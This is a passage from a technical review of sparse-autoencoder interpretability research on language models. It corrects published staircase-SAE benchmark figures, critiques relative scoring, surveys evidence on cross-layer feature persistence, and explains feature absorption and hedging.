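For the relative scores, the paper uses a scale on which TopK has the same values as above. On that scale the staircase entries sum to $24 + 66.5 + 130 + 101 = 321.5$ for feedforward blocks and $174 + 71.8 + 58 + 21 = 324.8$ for transformer blocks. The corrected improvements are:

| Comparison with TopK | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
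| Jacobian, feedforward layer | 8.54% | 1.1% |
| Staircase, feedforward block, absolute | 19.24% | 3.1% |
| Staircase, feedforward block, relative | 59.67% | 51.7% |
| Staircase, transformer block, absolute | −29.46% | −63.8% |
| Staircase, transformer block, relative | 63.15% | 72.0% |

The correction raises the staircase's relative improvement across transformer blocks but removes most of its absolute gain across feedforward blocks. If the errors that the paper gives for individual scores are independent, the remaining 3.1% has an uncertainty of about 3.5 percentage points and the Jacobian figure of 1.1% has one of about 3.7 points, so neither is distinguishable from zero. The uncertainties could be smaller if the designs share prompts.

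The small feedforward gain also comes entirely from layer 0, where the staircase saves 59,900. It loses 39,000 over the other three layers.

No corrected version of the paper by Fillingham and colleagues appears to exist. As of March 2026, its preprint page listed only the original version of 10 November 2025, with the uncorrected figures in the abstract.

### Why the Jacobian penalty gained so little

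Jacobian SAEs are trained for sparse connections, so it is surprising that they gain only about 1% on SCALAR, a benchmark of sparse connections. The comparison also favored them, because Fillingham and colleagues tried twelve nonzero values of $\lambda$ at each layer and reported the one with the best SCALAR score. The Jacobian SAEs still scored below TopK at layers 0 and 3.

Reconstruction error seems to be part of the answer. The paper includes a variant of the score that compares each reduced circuit with the circuit that keeps all connections, instead of with the original model. This mostly removes reconstruction error from the measurement. At layer 2, raising $\lambda$ from zero to its largest value cut the variant score from 102,700 to 9,500 but raised the ordinary SCALAR score from 156,900 to 402,700. So removing connections damaged the circuit much less, but the circuit had become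 a worse copy of the model.

The variant isn't a better benchmark on its own. SAEs that lose most of the information could score well on it, because removing connections may do little further damage. At layer 3, no nonzero value of $\lambda$ improved even the variant score.

The two methods also measure sparsity differently. The Jacobian penalty applies to the slopes on each token, whereas SCALAR keeps one list of connections for all tokens. If each token uses only a few connections but different tokens use different ones, the Jacobian is sparse but the list is still long. It is not clear how much this difference contributed.

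Fillingham and colleagues report the variant only for Jacobian SAEs, so there is no way to tell how much of any change in staircase SAEs' scores comes from the connections and how much from better reconstruction.

### The relative score rewards unused latents

A staircase SAE has more latents than the TopK SAEs it is compared with, so a staircase pair has more possible connections. Across the transformer block at layer $k$, counting from 0, the pair has $512(k+1)$ latents upstream and $512(k+2)$ downstream. It therefore has $(k+1)(k+2)$ times as many possible connections as a TopK pair, or 2, 6, 12 and 20 times at the four layers. Across feedforward blocks, the ratio is always 2.

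The relative score divides the absolute score by the number of possible connections. If the two designs have identical absolute scores, the staircase shows a relative improvement of 50% when it has twice as many possible connections and 95% when it has twenty times as many. The table compares these improvements, which come from the division alone, with the published ones.

| Part of the model | Ratio of possible connections | Improvement from equal absolute scores | Published improvement |
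|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward block, layer 0 | 2 | 50% | 77.8% |
| Feedforward block, layer 1 | 2 | 50% | 49.2% |
| Feedforward block, layer 2 | 2 | 50% | 46.5% |
| Feedforward block, layer 3 | 2 | 50% | 45.1% |
| Transformer block, layer 0 | 2 | 50% | 53.5% |
| Transformer block, layer 1 | 6 | 83.3% | 72.6% |
| Transformer block, layer 2 | 12 | 91.7% | 82.8% |
| Transformer block, layer 3 | 20 | 95% | 88.8% |

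The staircase beats the automatic improvement only at layer 0. Everywhere else, its better relative score hides a worse absolute one.

A staircase that switched off every inherited latent would have the same connections, predictions and absolute score as independent SAEs, but its relative score would improve by the amounts in the third column. In six of the eight comparisons, that improvement is larger than the one the trained staircase achieved.

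Fillingham and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They warn that adding inactive latents can inflate the relative score, so they report both scores. They still consider the relative score fairer for comparing designs with different numbers of possible connections, because the absolute score has the opposite bias and can favour small, densely connected dictionaries.

This concern has some merit. If a wider dictionary replaces one broad latent with ten narrow ones, the full list of connections may become ten times longer, even though each token still uses only one of them. The absolute score would penalise the wider dictionary for this. But someone reading a circuit has to understand the connections in it, however many others were possible. Counting the connections needed on each token would address the concern more directly, because a TopK pair has at most $K^2$ active connections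 per token at any width.

A second problem is that dividing the area by all possible connections effectively counts the error over the unmeasured part of a staircase pair's curve as zero. The experiments stop at 262,144 connections for both designs, which is every connection in a TopK pair but only half to one twentieth of those in a staircase pair.

If both designs had an error of exactly 1 however many connections they kept, the area under each curve would be about 262,144 over the measured range. The relative score would be 1 for TopK and 0.05 for the staircase at layer 3, a 95% improvement even though the curves are identical. If the staircase curve continued to the end of its range, both relative scores would be 1.

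The published numbers are not enough to tell whether the staircase would lose a complete comparison. At layer 3, its average KL divergence over the measured range is 1.62, against 0.72 for TopK. It would still have the better relative score if its error averaged less than 0.67 over the remaining 95% of connections, which seems quite possible.

Comparing SAEs of equal width would avoid both problems. Fillingham and colleagues already trained wide independent SAEs and an untied staircase for their reconstruction tests, but they report no SCALAR scores for either. Scores for the untied staircase would be particularly informative, because it differs from the ordinary staircase only in not sharing weights.

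### GPT-2 Small

Fillingham and colleagues also tested staircase SAEs on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. They used the feedforward blocks at layers 1, 6 and 11, with three prompts and a coarser version of the ranking. The scores all have the same units, so the totals are correct apart from rounding. The relative score improved by 38.7%, but the absolute score got worse by 22.6%.

| Layer | TopK absolute score (millions) | Staircase absolute score (millions) | Absolute change | Relative change |
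|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.13 | 6.48 | −5.7% | +47.1% |
| 6 | 8.25 | 8.97 | −8.7% | +45.6% |
| 11 | 6.62 | 10.30 | −55.6% | +22.2% |

The staircase pairs again have twice as many possible connections, so equal absolute scores would have produced a relative improvement of 50%. The improvement was smaller than that at all three layers. The paper presents the 38.7% as preliminary evidence that its findings extend to realistic models. I think the results more naturally suggest that the staircase needed more connections than TopK at every layer tested.

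Even that may overstate what the experiment shows, because the circuits were so small compared with the dictionaries. Each TopK SAE has 24,576 latents, so each pair of SAEs has about 604 million possible connections. The largest circuit kept one million of them, or 0.17%.

Dividing the areas by one million gives an average KL divergence between 6.1 and 10.3. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a uniform guess among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give at most 10.8, and less whenever the model itself is uncertain. On average, the reduced circuits from both designs predicted about as badly as a random guess, so comparing their errors provides little evidence about which design would give a simpler working circuit.

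### Whether the latents remain interpretable

Fillingham and colleagues tested whether staircase latents were harder to understand than TopK latents, which would make the sparser connections between them of little use. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 latents from each type of SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, human raters preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

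The difference of six is well within chance. Among the 690 comparisons with a preference, TopK won 50.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47 to 54% if the comparisons are independent. This rules out a large difference in interpretability, at least by the raters' standard. The paper does not specify how many raters there were, what they saw or how they were told to judge. A preference test also can't show how interpretable the latents are in absolute terms, since both options could have been poor.

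Still, this is the most reassuring result for the staircase design, because sharing weights between positions could easily have produced muddled latents and there is no sign that it did.

### Evidence from other researchers

No one appears to have independently replicated the staircase results. The closest work is *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, by Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026). They tested their own method and seven others on eight language models, including GPT-2 Small. None of the seven was a staircase or Jacobian SAE, but one used the same encoder matrix at every layer, with a separate decoder for each.

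One test measured how closely latents correspond between adjacent layers. The researchers multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the next layer's encoder, which estimates how strongly it would drive each latent there if its direction arrived unchanged. They then calculated the share of the total that went to the five strongest targets. On GPT-2 Small, this share averaged 18.5% with the shared encoder, 24.5% for ordinary TopK SAEs and 49.5% for the researchers' own method, which trains each layer's latents to predict the next layer's. The shared encoder was also the worst of the methods at preserving the model's output.

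Kaneko and colleagues conclude that giving latents the same index at every layer isn't enough to recover meaningful relationships between layers. This counts somewhat against the staircase, which also relies on shared weights and has no training objective for connections. But a staircase shares its decoder as well as its encoder, and the new latents it adds at each position might avoid the loss of flexibility that Kaneko and colleagues suspect in fully shared designs. Their measure also leaves out what the model computes between layers, so it could rank designs differently from SCALAR.

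## Whether features carry over from one layer to the next

Sharing latents between layers only makes sense if features persist, meaning that the model keeps representing a property in roughly the same direction at later layers. Two other claims about depth are easy to confuse with persistence. One is that the model computes later features from earlier ones, for example "Estonia" from "Baltic country" and "Estonian place name". The other is that later features are more specific, so that a feature for evidence of any kind is replaced by one for evidence in court.

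A staircase SAE needs only for features to persist from one layer to the next, which is also the claim with the best evidence. But researchers have measured only partial persistence, and on any one token a feature usually seems to persist for only a few layers.

### Matching latents in adjacent layers

The simplest test is to train a separate SAE at each layer and look for latents in adjacent layers that fire together. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using existing SAEs for GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents at each of 12 layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers, more than 6 billion pairs in all.

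A latent counted as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. For example, a latent for the word "panic" had a match at every step from layer 0 to layer 5. Pass-through latents were common but a minority, since more than half of the latents at each layer appeared or disappeared there, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

The exact share of pass-through latents depends on the threshold, which an experimenter chose by reading pairs of labels and judging whether they meant the same thing. GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, and some were wrong. It labelled one latent "padding or cushioning" when the latent fires on "pad" and "pads", and it gave the matching latent in the next layer, with a correlation of 0.99, a label about flat surfaces. Mistakes like this make identical latents look different, which raises the threshold and lowers the number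 of latents counted as pass-through. The count also weights rarely and frequently active latents equally, so the share among latents active on a typical token could be quite different.

A latent might also lack a match because the next SAE missed its feature. Balcells and colleagues checked for this by looking for the directions of unmatched latents in the next SAE's reconstruction error, where a missed feature should show up. They found no sign of these directions and concluded that the features probably no longer exist at the next layer.

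That conclusion is too strong. Suppose one SAE has a latent for red cars and the next has separate latents for "red" and "car". The red-car latent has no match, because the other two mostly fire when it doesn't. Their sum can still reproduce its direction, leaving none of it in the error, and the model may represent red cars exactly as before. A better test would project the whole activation vector onto the old direction, not just the error.

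### One dictionary for every layer

Separately trained SAEs can describe the same feature in different ways, so some of these mismatches may come from the SAEs. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training a single TopK SAE on activations from every layer, with the same encoder, decoder and biases for all layers. They applied this method to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and to GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. On the three Pythia models where they also trained single-layer SAEs, the shared SAE reconstructed activations about as well as those did.

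Latents were expected to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. On a single prompt, however, a latent's activity was mostly confined to one layer, and that layer could change from token to token.

To measure this, Lawson and colleagues turned each latent's activations into a distribution over layers. If latent $j$ has activation $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, then

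$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

The variance of $L$ is zero if the latent fires at only one layer. Over many tokens, a latent's variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(L \mid j) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid t, j)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid t, j]\big)$$

The first term on the right measures how much the layer varies within a token, and the second measures how much the latent's average layer varies between tokens. Averaged over latents, the variance on the left was 54 to 88% of the total variance of $L$ across all latents. The within-token term was only about 1 to 10% of the variance on the left.

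A latent can be active at different layers over many tokens without persisting from one layer to the next on any single token. For example, a hypothetical latent A that fires at layer 2 on half of its tokens and at layer 10 on the other half has a layer variance of 16, all of it between tokens. A hypothetical latent B that fires equally at every layer from 2 to 10 on every token has a layer variance of 6.7, all of it within tokens. Only B persists across layers, and the real latents were much more like A.

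This matters for interpreting staircase SAEs, because the count of active latents by chunk from Fillingham and colleagues would treat A and B alike.

Latents with a within-token share of 1 to 10% can still fire at more than one layer on a token, because variance grows with the square of distance and short runs contribute little. The table below varies how many adjacent layers a latent is active at on each token. The latent is in a 12-layer model and fires equally at all layers over many tokens, which gives a variance of 11.9.

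| Adjacent layers active per token | Within-token variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 10% |
| 12 | 11.9 | 100% |

Latents that stay active for two to four consecutive layers would produce roughly the reported range. In a 24-layer model, runs of about seven layers would still give less than 10%. The results are hard to reconcile with latents that stay active through most of the model, but they are compatible with shorter persistence.

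A latent can also switch off while its feature is still present. Lawson and colleagues found that activation vectors grow longer with depth, and they rescaled the vectors before encoding them. If an early layer adds a component that no later layer removes, and the vector then doubles in length, rescaling halves the component. Its latent may then no longer be among the 32 largest and so switch off.

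Alternatively, the model may keep the information but change its direction. To test this, the researchers applied a "tuned lens", a learned map from each layer's activations to the coordinates of the last layer, before encoding. The variance over many tokens fell to around 40% of the total. The within-token share rose, partly because that variance is its denominator. The activation plots showed only a modest increase in persistence, so direction changes that the tuned lens can undo do not explain most of the result.

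The shared SAE might also have learned a near-copy of each latent for each range of layers. Lawson and colleagues found few pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, which is evidence against this, but their comparison would have missed copies with different directions.

### What sharing an encoder costs

Of the methods Kaneko and colleagues tested, the shared-encoder baseline was the worst at preserving the model's output on all eight language models, including GPT-2 Small. The published KL divergences average 0.097 for the shared encoder, 0.083 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.048 for the researchers' sparse-to-sparse method.

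Another test measured how well one layer's latents predict the next layer's. It used linear regression on the latents' values before the TopK step, when every latent has a value. The previous layer's values explained 28% of the variance on average for the shared encoder, 33% for TopK SAEs and 59% for the sparse-to-sparse method. Because the encoders are linear, this mostly tests which directions the later encoder uses. Values along the shared encoder's directions were less predictable from the earlier activation vector than values along the separate encoders' directions.

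This is only weak evidence against sharing, because the baseline also has a much smaller dictionary. Each method has 16 latents per dimension at each layer. For GPT-2 small, that gives 12 separate encoders a total of 147,456 directions, but a single shared encoder only 12,288. A staircase SAE has as many encoder directions in total as the independent SAEs it replaces. Lawson and colleagues also shared a single encoder, but with 64 latents per dimension, and they found little loss in reconstruction. Dictionary size is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, but it may not be the only one, because the two studies use different measures.

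Another control by Kaneko and colleagues weakens the evidence from their connection measure, the share of a latent's total connection weight that goes to its five strongest targets. They trained an unrestricted map from one layer's latents to the next layer's. The five strongest targets received 77% of the weight, compared with 54% for the sparse-to-sparse method. But the map's latents explained only 31% of the variance in the next layer's values, no better than the 32% explained by copying the activation vector forward. A method can therefore produce highly concentrated connections without finding features that persist.

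The better evidence that features persist comes from the meanings of matched latents. For 50 latents at one layer of GPT-2 Large, one language model described each latent and its strongest match at the next layer, and another judged whether the two descriptions referred to the same concept. It judged that they did for 72% of the sparse-to-sparse pairs and 2% of random pairs.

The 72% figure is probably too high for ordinary latents, because the sparse-to-sparse method trains each layer to predict the next layer's latents, which rewards persistence. Kaneko and colleagues trained SAEs without this reward, to preserve the model's output, and these scored 48%. That seems a fairer estimate, although it comes from a small sample that no human checked.

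### Crosscoders give each layer its own direction

A staircase SAE has to use the same direction for a latent at every position. If the feature for French text points along $(1, 0)$ at one layer and $(0.6, 0.8)$ at the next, no single latent fits both. Crosscoders remove this restriction. They compute one set of latents from all the layers together and use a separate decoder to reconstruct each layer:

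$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

The French-text feature can then have one latent with two decoder directions.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), a research note they describe as preliminary. According to *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), crosscoders were originally meant to find features spread over several layers and to resolve superposition across those layers. The 2025 paper used them to align features between snapshots of a model taken during training.

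The drawback is that a latent has only one value per token. If a feature appears at layer 2 on one token and at layer 8 on another, the crosscoder cannot show the difference. Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design, which joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector, and abandoned it partly for this reason. They also doubted that one set of latents should describe every layer, because a token's early vectors mostly encode the token itself and its position, while attention later adds information about the surrounding text.

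Crosscoder latents can also look more persistent than they are, because having decoder directions of similar length at every layer is poor evidence that a latent's feature is present throughout the model. *fmxcoders*, a paper on an improved crosscoder, reports that standard crosscoders spread their decoder lengths evenly, but that on average only one or two layers effectively determine each latent's activation. The features may still be present at the other layers, since the encoder needs to read from only one layer if they all carry the same information.

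Even so, crosscoders did better than the shared encoder in Kaneko and colleagues' tests. On GPT-2 small, crosscoders had a KL divergence of 0.066, compared with 0.087 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.102 for the shared encoder. This fits the idea that features persist but change direction. However, crosscoders also have far more weights than the shared encoder, because they have an encoder and a decoder for every layer.

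### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, propose leaving out information that carries over instead of sharing latents for it. They choose a few layers and fit an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, from each chosen layer to the next:

$$h^{(m+1)} \approx A_m h^{(m)} + c_m$$

The later SAE then trains only on the residual, the part of the activation vector that the map does not predict. To reconstruct the later layer, the method applies the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adds the later SAE's output.

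Suppose the vector is $(2, 0)$ at one layer and $(2, 3)$ at the next, and the map copies the earlier vector unchanged. The residual is $(0, 3)$, so the later SAE doesn't need to encode the component that was already there.

The residual omits some of what the later layers computed, though, because the map also removes features that change direction consistently and any new feature that is linearly predictable from old ones.

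Poduval and colleagues tested the method on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B and on three sets of layers in Gemma-2-9B, with 65,536 latents per SAE. On Pythia, ReSAEs explained less of the variance in the activations than ordinary SAEs (78 to 86% compared with 82 to 90%, depending on the number of active latents). But the decoder directions of ReSAEs overlapped less, which suggests less duplication within each dictionary.

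ReSAEs nevertheless preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs when reconstructions replaced the activations at all the chosen layers. When each SAE received the original model's activations, ReSAEs did better at every sparsity level on Pythia. With 320 active latents per layer, the cross-entropy loss with ReSAEs was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. In a more realistic test, where each replacement changed the input to the next SAE, ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320 active latents, but ordinary SAEs did better when very few latents were active. In the same test on Gemma, with 160 active latents, the loss rose by between 0.74 and 1.09 with ReSAEs and by between 1.59 and 2.37 with ordinary SAEs.

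Part of this advantage may come from extra active latents. A ReSAE's reconstruction of layer 18 includes the reconstructions of layers 0, 6 and 12, which the affine maps carry forward. If each SAE has $K$ active latents, up to $4K$ latents contribute to layer 18, compared with $K$ for an ordinary SAE at that layer. In the Gemma experiment with seven chosen layers, up to $7K$ latents can contribute.

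The last reconstruction matters most because it replaces the whole residual stream and so is the only input to the rest of the model. Poduval and colleagues match the number of active latents per layer, which is reasonable if the goal is to describe all the layers at once. But separating the benefits of the residual and the additional latents would require a comparison with ordinary SAEs that have $4K$ active latents at layer 18.

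The tests of individual latents gave mixed results:

- In probing, a simple classifier predicts a property of the text from a few latents. With the five best latents on Pythia and 40 active per layer, accuracy was 87.9% for ReSAEs and 84.9% for ordinary SAEs, but the gap had nearly closed at 320. On Gemma, with seven chosen layers and 160 active latents, it was 90.1% and 86.5%.
- Removing the latents for a target concept and checking that mainly the intended classifier changes also favoured ReSAEs on Pythia with up to 160 active latents, when the researchers removed latents from every chosen layer. On Gemma, ReSAEs won under that rule but were slightly behind when the number of removed latents was fixed across the whole set of layers.
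- For removing an irrelevant attribute that happens to correlate with the correct answer, ordinary SAEs had the higher average in all eight settings on Pythia. Poduval and colleagues suggest that removing several residual latents together can also remove useful information.

They report that the affine maps explain a large fraction of the variance at later layers in both models, though on Gemma this fraction falls as the layers get further apart. The fit is good evidence that information persists in the activation vector as a whole, but weaker evidence about individual features, because a few directions with very high variance could account for most of it. Kaneko and colleagues' regression, which weighted all latents equally, explained only about a third of the variance for ordinary TopK SAEs, even between adjacent layers.

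### Features computed from earlier features

Most of the evidence that later features combine earlier ones consists of examples. Balcells and colleagues looked for patterns resembling the logical operations AND and OR. For AND, they measured necessity, the fraction of a later latent's firings on which an earlier latent also fires. A layer-2 latent for Estonia almost never fired without two layer-1 latents, one for the Baltic region and one for places such as Estonia (necessity of at least 0.999 for each).

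High necessity does not show that a later latent is the AND of two earlier ones, because an AND would also fire whenever both earlier latents did. For example, two earlier latents that fire on every country name would have perfect necessity for the Estonia latent, but the Estonia latent would not be their AND because it would stay off for France.

The OR examples have the opposite gap because they use sufficiency, the fraction of an earlier latent's firings on which the later latent also fires. If two earlier latents both have high sufficiency, either one is enough to predict the later latent, but other latents may account for most of the later latent's firings. Balcells and colleagues don't report how many latents fit either pattern.

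They tested causation by setting one latent to zero and measuring the change in a latent at the next layer. They sampled ten pairs from each of ten similarity bands at each of the 11 steps between layers. Pairs with more similar activations tended to show larger effects, but the relationship was weak. Removing one latent at a time also misses redundant causes. For example, if two active latents can each turn on a later latent, removing either one leaves the later latent on.

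Deleting a feature at one layer and checking whether a later feature disappears at the next doesn't show that the layer in between computed the later feature. If a direction passes through the residual stream unchanged, deleting it at one layer also removes it at the next, even though the layer in between did nothing with it. To show that the layer computed the later feature, researchers would have to block the direct path through the residual stream.

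Jacobian SAEs come closer to this because they compare latents on either side of a feedforward network, with no direct path around it. Farnik and colleagues found sparser slopes in trained models, which supports the claim that a feedforward network computes each output feature from relatively few input features. Their finding does not cover attention or computations that take several layers.

### More specific features at later layers

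The claim that features become more specific with depth has the least evidence. Balcells and colleagues grouped latents with similar firing patterns and found that in some groups a general latent appeared in an earlier layer than narrower ones. For example, a layer-2 latent fires on "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific text, while a related layer-4 latent fires mainly on evidence in court. In another group, a layer-5 latent for "special" in several contexts is followed by a layer-7 latent for "Special" in law-enforcement titles. The researchers say they have no theory of how this specialisation happens, and they do not estimate how common it is.

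In an OR pattern, by contrast, the later latent is at least as general as each of the earlier ones. Balcells and colleagues found a layer-1 latent for the word "Life" that fired whenever either of two layer-0 latents did. One of those was for organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other was for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". Kaneko and colleagues traced a latent for speech in GPT-2 Large that split into separate latents for what someone said and who said it, but they also found attribution latents that merged at a later layer.

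Even the examples of specialisation may reflect the SAEs more than the model, because the SAE at layer 4 may have split "evidence" where the SAE at layer 2 did not. Training dictionaries of several sizes at both layers would help distinguish these explanations. If a wider dictionary at layer 2 also had a latent for evidence in court, the model probably already made that distinction at layer 2.

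## How ordinary SAEs distort general and specific features

An ordinary SAE has a flat dictionary, in which no latent is designed to be more general than another. If a model represents both "animal" and "dog", a faithful dictionary would have a latent for each, and both would fire on a mention of a dog. Such a dictionary usually doesn't have the lowest training loss. If the SAE has room for both latents, it can keep fewer latents active by switching off the animal latent on dogs, which is called absorption. When there is room for only one, the SAE can reduce its error by mixing some "dog" into the animal latent, which is called hedging. Better optimisation would not remove either distortion, because both lower the loss.

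### Absorption in a two-feature example

Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors standing for the parent feature "animal" and the child feature "dog". With probability 0.2, the input is an animal other than a dog, and the activation vector is $p$. With probability 0.1, the input is a dog, and the activation vector is $p + c$. All other inputs give zero, so the child never occurs without its parent.

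In the faithful dictionary, the animal latent's encoder and decoder directions are both $p$, and the dog latent's are both $c$. In the absorbed dictionary, the animal latent's decoder direction is still $p$, but its encoder direction is $p - c$. The dog latent's encoder direction is still $c$, but its decoder direction is $p + c$. A dog's activation is $p + c$, and its dot product with the animal latent's encoder direction is $(p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 0$, so the animal latent stays off and the dog latent supplies both directions.

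| Input | Probability | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.2 | animal | animal |
| $p + c$ | 0.1 | animal and dog | dog |
| 0 | 0.7 | none | none |
| Average number active | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. The absorbed one activates fewer latents, so any pressure towards sparsity favours it. Its animal latent means "animal other than a dog", but someone who looked at its strongest examples would see cats and horses and probably label it "animal".

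Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that training can reach this solution by small steps. Their proof uses a family of dictionaries in which the animal latent reads $p - \delta c$ and the dog latent writes $c + \delta p$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. On a dog, the animal latent has value $1 - \delta$ and the dog latent has value 1, so the average total activation is

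$$0.2 + 0.1(2 - \delta) = 0.4 - 0.1\,\delta$$

A penalty on total activation therefore falls steadily as absorption increases, even though the number of active latents doesn't drop until $\delta$ reaches 1.

The result also holds if every decoder direction must have length 1. The proof lets the dog latent's decoder direction grow longer, which allows a smaller activation. With the length fixed at 1, the absorbed dog latent needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$, and the average total is 0.341, which is still below 0.4.

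Trained SAEs behave as the proof predicts. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on synthetic activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the SAE showed absorption in that pair but still recovered the other two features.

Absorption was partial when the relationship between the features was looser. In one test, where the child fired without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when the parent was alone. In another test, where the parent's strength varied, the parent's latent was only 0.22 with both features at full strength, and it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

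TopK SAEs face the same pressure, because each active latent uses part of a fixed budget. Chanin and colleagues tested batch TopK, which applies the limit to the average over a batch of inputs, with $K = 2$ and 12 features that included one parent and child. This SAE clearly showed absorption in that pair. Given the probabilities they used, each input contained 2.14 features on average, so a faithful dictionary would have exceeded the budget, while one with absorption needs only 1.9 latents. The test does not show whether absorption would occur with a budget large enough for every feature. In language models the budget is probably too small, though nobody knows how many features are present on a typical token.

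### Hedging when there is room for only one latent

Now suppose the SAE has a single latent for the same data, with the same direction $u$ for its encoder and decoder and no biases. If $u$ points exactly along $p$, the latent reconstructs other animals perfectly and misses the $c$ component on dogs, for an average squared error of 0.1. If $u$ tilts from $p$ towards $c$ by an angle $\theta$, the error is

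$$E(\theta) = 0.2 - 0.1(\cos 2\theta + \sin 2\theta)$$

This is smallest at $\theta = 22.5°$, where it equals about 0.059. The tilt raises the error on other animals from 0 to 0.15 but cuts the error on dogs from 1 to 0.29. The mixture has a lower overall error because squaring gives one large miss more weight than several small ones.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and found it in trained single-latent SAEs. In their test, the parent was present on a quarter of inputs, and the child on a fifth of those. The trained latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent, close to the ratio of 0.24 predicted by the calculation above. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the faithful one.

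The tilt depends on how common the child is. If 10% of inputs had only the parent and 30% had both the parent and the child, the best direction would be 40° from the parent, almost halfway to the child.

Hedging doesn't need a parent and a child. Correlation between two features is enough, and when the features tended to avoid each other, the latent picked up a negative amount of the missing one. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both correlated features correctly. For a strict parent and child, however, the second latent makes absorption possible. Widening a dictionary can therefore replace one distortion with the other. (Matryoshka SAEs use nested losses to reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries are more prone to hedging.)

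Measuring hedging in a language model is harder because the true features are unknown. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training it alongside a copy without them. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should change along the directions of the new latents, which now represent the missing features separately. The researchers measured this change and subtracted the change along 64 random directions. They compared decoder directions because absorption alters the parent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

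In tests on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, with SAE widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, but it did not reach zero at any width. The trend with width is good evidence for the theory. The nonzero value in the widest SAE is weaker evidence, because random directions may be too lenient a control. Learned directions tend to lie where activations vary most, and ordinary differences between two training runs could also be larger there.

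In one example that fits the account well, a single new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control the styling of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link CSS files and other resources.

### The first-letter experiment

To find absorption in a language model, researchers need a property they can check on every token. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. Each prompt lists a few words with their first letters and ends with a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model has to supply. The residual-stream vector at "dog" should then contain a "starts with D" feature, which is the parent of any feature for the word "dog" itself.

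The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public Google DeepMind collection, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, which reads the letter from the activation vector along a single direction. They then selected the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction.

No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. At low L0, the latent for a letter rarely fired on words that start with other letters, but it missed many words that start with its own. At high L0, it caught more of the right words but also fired on wrong ones. The best L0 differed from letter to letter, so changing the whole SAE's sparsity would not fix every latent.

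For example, one latent at layer 3 looks like a "starts with S" latent because it fires on most tokens that start with S, but it misses "short". A second latent, which fires on variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the first latent does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

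Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When the researchers first removed the S direction from this latent's decoder, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model represented the S feature on "short" and used it to answer, even though the SAE's S latent was off.

#### Counting absorption across SAEs

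The researchers then turned this case into a procedure they could run on hundreds of SAEs:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. There may be more than one, since a letter's latent can split into upper-case and lower-case versions. The procedure adds latents to a small classifier for as long as each new one raises its F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are off. If a letter has more than 200 of these, take a random sample of 200.
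3. On each token, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each active latent were set to zero.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

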